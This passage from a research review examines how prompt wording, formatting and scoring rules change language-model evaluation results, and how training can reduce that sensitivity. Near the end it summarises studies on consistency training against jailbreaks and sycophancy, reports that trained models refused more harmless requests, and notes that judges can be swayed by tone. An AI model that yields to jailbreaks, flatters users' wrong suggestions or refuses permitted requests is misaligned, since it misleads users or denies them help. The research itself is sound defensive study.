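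Rewriting a whole reply could change details that the human labels don't capture. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this by adding a fixed text before or after each of 600 replies and leaving the reply itself unchanged. Additions that changed only the tone reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, compared with at most 0.6% for the other language-model judges. When each model judged the same input three times, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were inconsistent on 0.5% of replies and Llama Guard 4's on about 0.3%. Deliberately misleading additions had larger effects on some judges.

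Zhou and colleagues call the tone effects suggestive, because they were above the noise but did not pass a stricter test for a consistent direction. Some tone-only texts made judges correctly flag harmful replies that they had missed. The effects also depend on the judge and the grading prompt. None of the added texts changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI guard model, which is less than its own inconsistency of 1.5%. The 0.6% limit also held for GPT-4o-mini when a shorter prompt told it to ignore tone and grade only the content.

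### Sensitivity to wording is not evidence of reliance on position

These experiments show that classifiers, probes and judges can rely on wording or format. No single experiment proves that a mechanism is position-keyed, because the edits change wording as well as position. For example, a multiple-choice layout adds option letters and line breaks, so a content-keyed mechanism that detects those symbols could produce Devbunova's results.

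Two of the studies come closer to testing position. In one of the rewrites used by Nayan and colleagues, text added before the question moved it later in the input, but the probe's AUC stayed at 0.99. This is evidence against that probe relying on the question's usual position. Zhou and colleagues tested judges by adding three tone-only texts before harmful replies and one after them. The text placed after the replies made no judge change a correct "unsafe" verdict, while the others did in some judges. Position may have contributed to this difference, since text placed before a reply also shifts the reply, but the texts differed in wording too, and Zhou and colleagues did not try the same text in both places.

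Li and colleagues, whose two-question test appeared in the discussion of role separation, tested wording and position separately. They added words typical of attacks to harmless prompts and measured false refusals in both defended chat models and separate guard models. They also put five harmless questions in one prompt and compared how often models answered the question in each position.

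## How far do benchmark scores depend on prompt format?

A benchmark is a set of test questions with known answers. Developers usually run a model on it in a single prompt format and report the share of right answers as the model's score. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing only the format can change the score a great deal.

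They wrote a grammar that generates formats people might plausibly use. A format such as "Passage: … || Answer: …" consists of field names, a separator after each name (here a colon) and a joiner between the fields (here "||"). The grammar varies the separators, the joiners, the capitalization and the style of list labels, such as (A), [A] or Roman numerals. It does not change the field names or their order.

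Sclar and colleagues tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples per prompt. The spread, meaning the gap between the best and worst format, had a median of 7.5 percentage points and a maximum of 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83% in a task with four possible answers. Changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised it from 61% to 71% in another task. These edits barely move the rest of the text, so the changes in accuracy aren't evidence that the models rely on position.

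Testing every format on every question takes too many model answers, so Sclar and colleagues built a search tool called FormatSpread. It uses half its answers to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. At each step it draws a plausible accuracy for every format from the results so far, picks the format with the highest or lowest draw, and tests it on a few more questions. With 320 formats and 51,200 answers, it estimated the spread between best and worst to within one point, whereas dividing the answers equally among the formats gave an error of four points. FormatSpread found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 on GPT-3.5.

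The best format for one model was often not the best for another, so comparing models in a single format is unreliable. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time.

### Fifteen edits to newer models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested whether newer models still have this problem. They revised the study in October 2026, though its two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025. The other six main models are open-weight Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 15 edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks:

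- Word-level edits add typos, drop common words, split or merge words, or insert extra spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or newlines at each end of the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation.
- Paraphrasing rewords the question, using GPT-4o.

GPT-5 checked 2,400 examples of the word-level edits most likely to change a question's meaning. It classified 99.8% as keeping the information needed to answer, and its labels matched those of human experts in 94% of cases.

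All eight models lost accuracy under some of the edits. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest average drop without worked examples. Padding with quotation marks lowered its score by 21.6 points, about half of its original 43.5%. With worked examples, the same padding lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 27.3 points.

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even a swap between two neighbours. Most edits reordered the models slightly, but padding with quotation marks or newlines reordered them a lot. Without worked examples, the rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0.94 after one swap between neighbours) averaged between 0.80 and 0.91 for most edits, but only 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for newlines.

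### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

Romanou and colleagues also separate the variation in a model's results into a part due to the questions and a part due to the prompts. Suppose a model answers four questions, each in four versions, and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Question | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Share right | Variance within question |
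|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 16 results are 1, so their total variance is 0.25. It splits as follows:

total variance = variance of the shares right + average variance within a question

0.25 = 0.125 + 0.125

The brittleness score, which is the within-question part divided by the total, is 50% here. The model gets half the questions right in every version, so its overall accuracy doesn't show that two of the four answers depend on the prompt.

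Prompts accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial models. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so any random variation between runs counts as an effect of the prompt. They therefore treat these shares as upper limits.

Guessing also raises the brittleness score. If a model picks one of four options at random on every question, its expected accuracy is the same on all of them, so nearly all of its variance lies within questions. This could explain why prompts account for more than half of the variance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Romanou and colleagues instead propose that many models are now about equally competent on this benchmark, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to the prompt. The score alone doesn't distinguish sensitivity to formatting from guessing.

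### What padding shows about position

Padding at the start of a text should disrupt a mechanism that reads from fixed positions, as filler may have done in Yudin's addition model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for prompts without worked examples.

| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks at both ends | −1.9 | −0.8 | −21.6 |
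| Spaces at both ends | +1.5 | +0.8 | −3.6 |
| Newlines at both ends | +1.0 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 | −9.3 |
| Extra spaces inside the text | −6.5 | −4.5 | −9.4 |

Claude and GPT-5 lost less than two points on average from any padding, so they probably don't locate the question and its options by their distance from the start. All three models lost between 6 and 10 points from the most harmful word-level edit. Typos and inserted spaces also shift later words, but they mainly break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. The results for Claude and GPT-5 therefore fit a dependence on exact tokens better than a dependence on fixed positions.

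Llama's large loss isn't good evidence of position-keying either. Quotation marks and spaces add the same number of characters, yet the quotation marks caused a loss six times as large. The shifts may differ in tokens, because software often merges a run of spaces into one token, but a difference of a few tokens seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Quotation marks also carry meaning, since they can suggest that the question is something to discuss rather than answer.

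Padding is an imperfect position shift because it also adds new tokens. It is also a weak test for models with RoPE, which are largely unaffected by the shift from padding at the start. Padding at the end increases the distance from the question to the reply by only a few tokens. Neither kind of padding changes the order of the options or the roles in the chat template, so a model that favours the first option, or follows whatever text comes first, could easily pass this test.

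GPT-5's average loss from padding is small, but the loss varies widely across benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the six benchmarks, which gave a range of 0 to 10.9 points for GPT-5's average loss and 0.2 to 4.8 for Claude's. An average can reach 10.9 only if at least one benchmark has a loss that large, so some padding must have hurt GPT-5 badly on one benchmark and done little harm, or even helped, on others.

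With worked examples in the prompt, spaces lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12 points and newlines lowered it by 20. Newlines often separate the examples, so five more of them may obscure where the real question starts. Quotation marks reduced the score to 10.7%, about half of what random guessing among the valid options would get. A score that low means the model either chose wrong answers more often than random guessing would, or failed to give answers in a form the software could recognise. The second is plausible, because the software accepted only answers inside a special answer tag.

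### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring rules of this kind. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark and scored the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the usual method was log-likelihood scoring, which picks the option the model gives the highest probability, regardless of what the model would write. In the other method, a second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the reply and judged whether it matched the correct answer.

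Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points. Model rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates for the same four open-weight models.

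| Benchmark | Log-likelihood | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The judge's correlations rise to between 0.90 and 0.95 when three commercial models are included, but this comparison is less demanding because a much stronger model will usually outscore a weak one whatever the template. A fixed rule can also work well. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and the correlation was 0.96, the same as with the judge.

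*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) directly measured how often the software could read an answer. The study collected 140,000 replies from four older models, using five "wrappers" that asked for the same answer in different forms, such as a single word or a small piece of JSON, a common data format.

| Model | Accuracy range across wrappers | Range in share of readable answers |
|---|---|---|
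| Phi-4 | 76.3 points | 96.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Controlling for the model, the task and the wrapper, a 10-point rise in readable answers was associated with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy. Part of this link is automatic, because an unreadable answer counts as wrong, but it still shows that models lost points because their answers were unreadable. When the wrapper asked for JSON, Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with formatting marks that the instructions had forbidden. The software could read only 2.8% of the model's answers, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%.

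Mehta limited replies to 24 tokens, which probably made the problem worse, since a model that reasons before answering can reach the limit before it gives an answer. Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the results. Mehta padded the prompts to similar lengths, and the accuracy range averaged 39 points both in the full data and in the cases where the lengths matched best.

Scoring a model's written replies doesn't always give higher scores than log-likelihood, and neither method is right for every model. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. On one benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by log-likelihood and 45.7% when software extracted the answer from its written reply. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by log-likelihood and 85.9% from its replies. These gaps are extreme, and the median among the eight affected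 models was 2.8 points.

The audit also found errors unrelated to the models' knowledge. One official script stopped each reply at the first newline, which cut Qwen3.6 off before it had answered. Another left unreadable answers out of the total, so Gemma-4 scored 100% after giving readable answers to only 2 of 1,000 questions, both correct.

Whether an answer the grader can't parse should count against the model depends on what the score is for. A test of how much science a model knows should accept a right answer with a missing tag, but a company whose software needs valid JSON should count invalid output as a failure.

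### What remains with better scoring

Better scoring makes average accuracy much steadier, but the answers to individual questions still change with the template. Hua and colleagues had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, with all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, one model's answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. The share was 14% on ARC-Challenge and 48% on GPQA Diamond. Random sampling doesn't explain the changes, because the models always chose the most likely next token.

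Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether an answer is correct. This fairly describes the averages, but not GPQA, where results changed on nearly half the questions. As the worked matrix above shows, gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, leaving the average almost unchanged. These changes matter little to someone comparing average scores, but a user asking a single question may get a right or wrong answer depending on the template.

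The disagreement with Romanou and colleagues is also smaller than it looks, because the two groups mostly tested different edits. Hua and colleagues used clean rewordings from GPT-4o. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o's paraphrases lowered scores for Claude and the open-weight models by at most 1.2 points when the prompts had no worked examples, although GPT-5 lost 5.7. Typos and stray characters, which Hua and colleagues did not test, caused larger and more consistent losses.

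Some of those losses would remain under any sensible scoring method. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, word-level edits reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models had copied altered words into their code, such as "numbe r" for "number". The program wouldn't run, even if a lenient judge might recognise the intended logic.

### Option order and option letter

A model that is unsure of the answer to a multiple-choice question may favour whichever option comes first, or it may favour the letter A. In an ordinary test the first option is always labelled A, so the test can't distinguish the two biases. The evaluation-awareness probes confound format and context in a similar way.

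Suppose a question asks for the capital of France and offers Paris and Rome.

| Layout | Favours the first line | Favours the letter A | Goes by the answer's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Paris, B. Rome | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| A. Rome, B. Paris | Rome | Rome | Paris |
| B. Paris, A. Rome | Paris | Rome | Paris |

When a multiple-choice question lists cities as answers, a model may favour whichever answer is on the first line, which is a position-keyed bias. It may instead favour the letter A, which is a content-keyed bias, although it depends on the label rather than the answer the label stands for. Swapping the cities but not the letters can reveal either bias but can't distinguish them, because A is still on the first line. Swapping only the letters distinguishes them by moving A to another line.

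Labels can affect accuracy even when the order of the text stays the same. In one task about pairs of sentences, Sclar and colleagues changed the sentences' labels from [I] and [II] to [A] and [B] without reordering them, and accuracy rose from 36% to 61%.

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, changing the order and the labels of the answer options separately. They measured consistency as the share of a question's prompt versions that gave the most common answer. On questions with a right answer, consistency averaged 0.94 for paraphrases, 0.83 when they replaced the option letters with numbers or symbols, and 0.49 when they shuffled the options. On questions about opinions and values, shuffling reduced it to 0.33.

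The consistency measured for shuffled options may be too low. Kamal and colleagues describe translating numbers and symbols back into the original letters, but they describe no such step for shuffled options. If they compared answers by letter, a model that always chose Paris would look inconsistent whenever Paris moved from A to B. The result for changed labels doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the choice of label affects the answer.

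*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) gives a cleaner measure of order effects, because it tracked each answer to a survey question by its meaning. When the options of a question about interest in politics were reversed, the share of people choosing a given answer fell by 4.4 points. The share changed by at most half a point for the OpenAI and Qwen models, but fell by 10.6 points for Mistral. People show order effects too, then, and some models show smaller ones than people do. A single survey question can't establish how common such effects are on benchmarks, where most questions have a right answer.

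### Consistency in current models

The strongest models of late 2026 answer easy questions correctly almost every time, but their rare errors matter when a task needs many right answers in a row. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture.

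The researchers ran every question six times. Their strictest score estimates how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 answers in total. If a question has c right answers out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen tries are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The family's score is the product of this figure over its four questions. One wrong answer among the 24 leaves ordinary accuracy at 96%, but it lowers the family's score to 5/15, or 33%.

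| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors were random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

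Rigid scoring is unlikely to have caused these errors. A language model graded the replies, and a second model flagged only about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly defensible.

Much of the shortfall is unrelated to format. On average, about half came from questions that a model answered inconsistently across runs of exactly the same prompt. The rest came from questions that a model failed on all six runs. The variants could matter there, but they change more than the format, since some change the right answer and others change the picture. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which suggests that it was simply harder. About three quarters of all wrong answers were errors in reading an image, such as miscounting objects.

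The failure rates are also higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. On families without images, the nine best models got all 16 answers right 83% to 97% of the time.

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model did seem to take a shortcut, either answering a familiar version of the question or accepting a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed the detail on which the answer depends. This behaviour is content-keyed, because the wording that the new riddle shares with the old one triggers it.

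With high reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 98% of the mathematical and symbolic families, compared with 55% at low effort. The extra reasoning made little difference in the visual families. Reasoning also helped less with the edited prompts in *Brittlebench*. The most harmful word-level edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.8 points, and reasoning reduced that loss to 2.4 points.

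### Reporting a score over several formats

Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores over plausible formats instead of a single number. Reported this way, Claude Opus 4.5's six-benchmark average in *Brittlebench* is 78.6% in the original format and ranges from 72.2% to 80.1% over 15 edits. GPT-5's average is 74.0% in the original format and ranges from 64.7% to 74.8% over the edits.

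Although these ranges overlap, Claude scored 2.7 to 10.0 points higher than GPT-5 in the original format and in all 15 edited ones. Comparisons of two models should therefore be made format by format, and should report how often which model leads changes and by how much the scores differ.

The range of scores also depends on how many formats are tested. Sclar and colleagues estimated that testing 20 formats instead of 10 would widen the range by at least five points for about 17% of tasks. Chance widens it too. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of five formats, and each format is tested on a different set of 200 questions, the best and worst scores will differ by about 6.6 points on average, even though format has no effect. Using the same questions for every format removes much of this noise, and what remains can be measured by repeating the runs.

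The studies in this section suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose the formats before seeing any results, and include ones that real users would write. Keep changes of wording, changes of position, and requests for a particular answer form in separate groups.
2. Run every question in every format several times and save the full replies. Berriche and colleagues point out that researchers can then correct a scoring rule without running the model again.
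3. Count unreadable answers separately, and keep them in the total. Check a sample of the scores by hand.
4. Report the average, the lowest and highest scores, the number of formats, and the share of questions whose answer changes from right to wrong. Compare that share with how often answers change between runs of the same prompt.
5. In multiple-choice tests, move the options and the letters independently, and record which answer the model chose by its content.

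Sclar and colleagues accept that testing a single prompt format is enough for a developer who will use only that format in a product. Supporting a claim that one model knows more than another requires testing several, particularly when the models' scores are only a few points apart.

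## What training makes a model robust to reformatting?

Developers can make a model less sensitive to format by varying the format of the training data, penalising the model for giving different answers to the same example in two formats, or training its internal activations to be similar across formats. Reporting scores over several formats measures this sensitivity but doesn't reduce it.

### Varying the format in the data

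*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. Language models rewrote each question as a true/false statement, a sentence with a blank to fill in, and an open question, with three wordings per format. After screening, 11,842 questions remained. A model counts as solving a question in a format if it answers at least two of the three wordings correctly.

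The researchers then fine-tuned GLM4-9B, an open-weight model. One version was trained on every question in all four formats. Another was trained on a random 30% of the questions in all four formats and the rest only as multiple choice. A control was trained on the same number of examples as the 30% version, all of them multiple choice.

| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in | Open | Solved in all four |
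|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in four formats | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| All questions in four formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

The control improved at multiple choice, but the share of questions it solved in all four formats didn't rise, so the amount of training doesn't explain the gains from varied formats. Expanding 30% of the questions gave about two thirds of the full gain. Full training doubled the share of questions that Llama-3.1-8B solved in all four formats, from 6.7% to 13.4%. The 32B GLM4 model rose from 26.0% to 31.1%, and even before this training it did better than the fully trained 9B model.

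Liu and colleagues define robustness as the share of questions solved in all four formats among those solved in at least one. By this measure, GLM4-9B improved from 15.8% to 21.3%. Guessing distorts this measure, because a coin toss would solve half of the true/false questions. A better denominator is the number of questions solved in the fill-in format, where answers are hard to guess. The share of those also solved in the other three formats rose from 49% to 60% with full training, so the model became more consistent as well as more accurate. Some of the remaining inconsistency comes from rewriting the questions, since human annotators judged that only about 92% of the rewrites preserved the intended answer.

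The losses in accuracy were small. After full training, multiple-choice accuracy was half a point lower than the control's. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, full training raised accuracy by 0.9 points on multiple choice, 0.1 on true/false and 1.2 on open questions. The version with 30% of questions expanded lost 1.5 points on true/false.

### Penalising disagreement between versions

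A consistency loss adds a direct penalty for disagreement to the usual loss. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested one called PPCL. For one example in several versions, it is

loss = average cross-entropy + λ × average of JS(p, q) over all pairs of versions

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Cross-entropy is the usual loss. The distributions p and q are the model's output probabilities for two versions, averaged over the tokens of the answer. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when p and q match. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Sadrieh set it to 1.

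Suppose two versions of a prompt ask the same yes/no question, and the right answer is "Yes".

| Probability of "Yes" in the two versions | Average cross-entropy | JS | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |

In the last row, the model is wrong both times and the penalty for inconsistency is zero, so only the cross-entropy pushes it towards the right answer.

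This matters most when there are no labels. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) finds the answer that a model gives to more than half of the versions and trains the model towards that answer on all of them. In Qwen2.5-3B, this raised agreement between versions by an average of 11.6 points over 11 datasets, and F1, a measure of accuracy, by 8.9 points. But on a dataset about word meanings, where the model was weak to begin with, agreement rose from 85% to 87% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

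A consistency loss can also distinguish position from content if its pairs move tokens to different places, since it teaches only the invariances that its pairs contain. We can see this in the three-token heads from the start by treating their attention as output. When B and C trade places, the head that favours place 2 moves most of its attention from B to C, which gives a JS of 0.29, while the head that favours token B has a JS of zero. If both versions keep B in place 2 and differ only in punctuation, the penalty is zero for both heads.

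PPCL also can't compare a reply of "B" with a reply of "Paris", because it requires both versions to have the same answer text. Sadrieh had to leave out templates with a different answer text, so the method can't link the four formats that Liu and colleagues used.

### Results on unseen prompts

Sadrieh trained four Llama and Qwen models on 48 datasets, each with several human-written prompt templates, and tested them on 11 datasets with their own templates, for tasks not in training. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure the overlap between the model's reply and the reference answer. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B. Its last column gives the within-question variance described in the last section, counting only questions that the model solves with at least one template.

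| Training | Worst template | Average | Variance within a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.274 | 0.481 | 0.149 |
| Several templates, shuffled | 0.309 | 0.522 | 0.114 |
| Several templates, one per batch | 0.369 | 0.540 | 0.115 |
| Several templates with PPCL | 0.371 | 0.521 | 0.124 |
| Several templates with merged gradients | 0.304 | 0.500 | 0.067 |

Training on varied templates helped, and PPCL added little beyond what a simple change of schedule achieved. PPCL's results also depended heavily on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B it had the best worst-template score of any method, but in both Qwen models its average score was lower than that of training on the first template alone.

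The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between versions shows why. Sadrieh measured it on the first token of the reply, both for new examples in the training templates and for the unseen tasks. The columns cover different tasks, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Training | Llama 1B, trained templates | Llama 1B, unseen tasks and templates | Llama 8B, trained templates | Llama 8B, unseen tasks and templates |
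|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template (average of three runs) | 0.120 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.078 |
| Several templates, shuffled | 0.032 | 0.084 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Several templates with PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 | 0.021 | 0.062 |

On the trained templates, variation alone removed about three quarters of the disagreement, and PPCL removed a little more. On unseen tasks and templates, neither helped the 1B model, while the 8B model improved by 14% to 21%. The 1B model seems to have learned to treat its training templates alike, but not templates in general. This test may exaggerate that failure because it changes the task and the templates together.

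Sadrieh's own method, Prompt-TIES, changes how parameter updates are combined when a model trains on several versions of an example together. Each version produces a gradient, which specifies a change to every parameter. In Llama-3.2-1B, the changes from at least two versions had opposite signs for 57% of the parameters. Suppose three versions give changes of +3, +1 and −2 for one parameter. Ordinary training uses the average, 0.67. Prompt-TIES first discards the smallest 20% of each version's changes. For each parameter, it then picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction, which gives 2 in this example.

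Compared with shuffled templates, this cut the variance within a question by 41% in Llama-3.2-1B and 55% in Qwen3-0.6B, on unseen tasks and templates. But the worst template scored no better, and the average score fell by 2.2 and 0.7 points respectively on a 100-point scale. In the two 8B models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights, the advantage was slight or absent.

*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), a shorter comparison, also found that more elaborate losses mostly failed to beat varied data. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates remained 40% to 57% of the model's performance. The paper recommends using one template per batch as the most reliable way to improve the worst case. The thesis prefers shuffling, but the choice of schedule matters much less than the gap that remains with either one.

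### Consistency training for safety behaviour

A user's opinion or a role-play story can change a model's answer when it shouldn't. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat this as a consistency problem and test consistency training on models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their output-level method records the model's reply to a clean prompt, then trains the model to give the same reply when the misleading text is added. Pinneri and Louizos did something similar with guard models and paraphrases.

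On one set of jailbreaks, the training reduced the attack success rate against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. Averaged over two test sets of jailbreaks and two of these harmless requests, the trained model complied with 5.7% of the jailbreaks and answered 75.5% of the harmless requests. With a second method, which trains activations instead of replies, the model complied with 38.1% of the jailbreaks but answered 88.3% of the harmless requests.

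The recorded replies are fixed before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models trained on fixed replies memorise surface forms. In their alternative, OPCT, the model writes its own reply to the misleading prompt at every step, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each token of that reply given the clean prompt. The quantity to reduce is

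ln(probability given the misleading prompt) − ln(probability given the clean prompt)

If the user's wrong suggestion raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.6, the difference is ln 6, or 1.79.

Across three models, the share of questions answered with the user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with fixed replies and to 8.1% with OPCT. The test questions were new but used the same prompt format as the training data. The jailbreak test was harder because the researchers trained a separate attacker against each defended model, and the attacker could use phrasings absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded on 12% and 4% of test cases for two Qwen3 models trained with fixed replies, compared with 0% and 1% under OPCT. In the sycophancy experiment, training on fixed replies also lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while OPCT kept them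 within about 7 points of the original.

### Does the internal mechanism change?

Liu et al. and Han, Fujimoto et al. measured only behaviour. The other studies also examined their models' internals, and the results give reason not to infer a mechanism from consistent answers.

Irpan and colleagues first used activation patching to check that activations affect the model's answers. When they replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations on a misleading prompt with those from the clean prompt, the share of answers that avoided the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. Their activation-level method trains the model to produce the clean-prompt activations itself, by penalising the squared distance between the two prompts' activations over the tokens they share at the end. In the published examples, the user's opinion comes before the question and pushes it to a later position, so the method also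 trains the model to represent the question in the same way after it has moved.

In Gemma 3 4B, training on activations kept the activations for the two prompts close together. Training on replies also reduced sycophancy, but it moved the activations further apart. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two methods change the model in different ways, even though they improve its behaviour about equally.

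Hejabi and colleagues measured how similar the final-layer vector just before the answer is across templates. Their training raised this cosine similarity in 10 of 11 datasets, by 0.04 on average. On the four datasets where the comparison is most informative, examples with different correct answers stayed at least as far apart as before, so the training had not simply made all the vectors alike.

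One of Sadrieh's experiments suggests that similar vectors may be a by-product of robustness. CoIN, a published contrastive method, pulls together the vectors for versions of the same example and pushes apart those for different examples. It normally does this at the last token of the answer. The vectors were well separated there, but the separation was largely absent at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers. Sadrieh moved the training target to that token. In the two small models, the separation there rose from 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.61 in both, but robustness did not improve, and the average score fell by 0.4 points in one model and 4.4 in the other.

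None of these measurements shows whether a model switched from a position-keyed to a content-keyed mechanism. Researchers could find out by running Gur-Arieh and colleagues' patching test before and after training and checking whether the copied vector still points to a clause's place in the list.

### Holding out a family of formats

A model trained on many formats may have learned a separate rule for each. Yudin's addition models, for example, failed at the start of the text, a position their training didn't cover. Scores on the trained formats can't distinguish separate rules from a general one, so the decisive test is performance on a family of formats not used in training.

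On three datasets with 15 templates each, Hejabi and colleagues trained models on the first 5 or 10 templates and tested them on the last 5. On a fourth dataset, they trained on 5 and tested on the other 5. Training on more templates generally improved accuracy and agreement on the unseen ones, though on one dataset training on 10 did slightly worse than training on 5. But all the templates came from the same collection and posed the same kind of classification question, so the test covers new wordings but not a new family of templates. Sadrieh's unseen templates also came from that collection.

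The multiple-choice control of Liu and colleagues tests unseen format families, but only after training on a single format. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points on multiple choice but only 1.0 on true/false, fell by 2.2 on fill-in and stayed the same on open questions. In their main experiment, they trained on all four formats, and BIG-Bench Hard added new questions but no new format, so the experiment can't show whether varied training transfers better to unseen formats.

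With their data, researchers could run the missing test of whether the gains extend to an unseen format. They could train on three formats, test on the fourth, and repeat this with each format held out in turn. A control trained on the same number of examples in one format would show how much of any gain comes from variety. If performance on the held-out format improved nearly as much as it does when training includes that format, the model would have learned something more general than how to handle each trained format separately. To test position in particular, the held-out format should contain the same tokens as a trained one in a different arrangement.

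### Formats that carry meaning

Some changes of format should change the answer. A model should translate a question that arrives as data for a translation task, but answer the same question when it stands alone. If a developer treated role markers as formatting and trained the model to give the same reply with and without them, the training would work against role separation. Quotation marks can also change the correct response. A person who asks what "delete everything" means is asking for an explanation, so the model should not treat the quoted words as an instruction.

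Multiple-choice options can also be part of a question's meaning. "Which of these cities is furthest north?" cannot be answered without the list, and Liu and colleagues screened out questions like this. Even for the questions they kept, recognising an answer is easier than producing it, so a model that solves only the multiple-choice version may fail the open-ended one because it lacks the knowledge rather than robustness.

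Irpan and colleagues warn that their models could learn to ignore too much. They found little damage to instruction following but acknowledge that their tests were not exhaustive. The extra refusals of harmless requests are consistent with their warning. A story or a professional context sometimes makes a request acceptable, and a model trained to ignore such context may refuse the request anyway.

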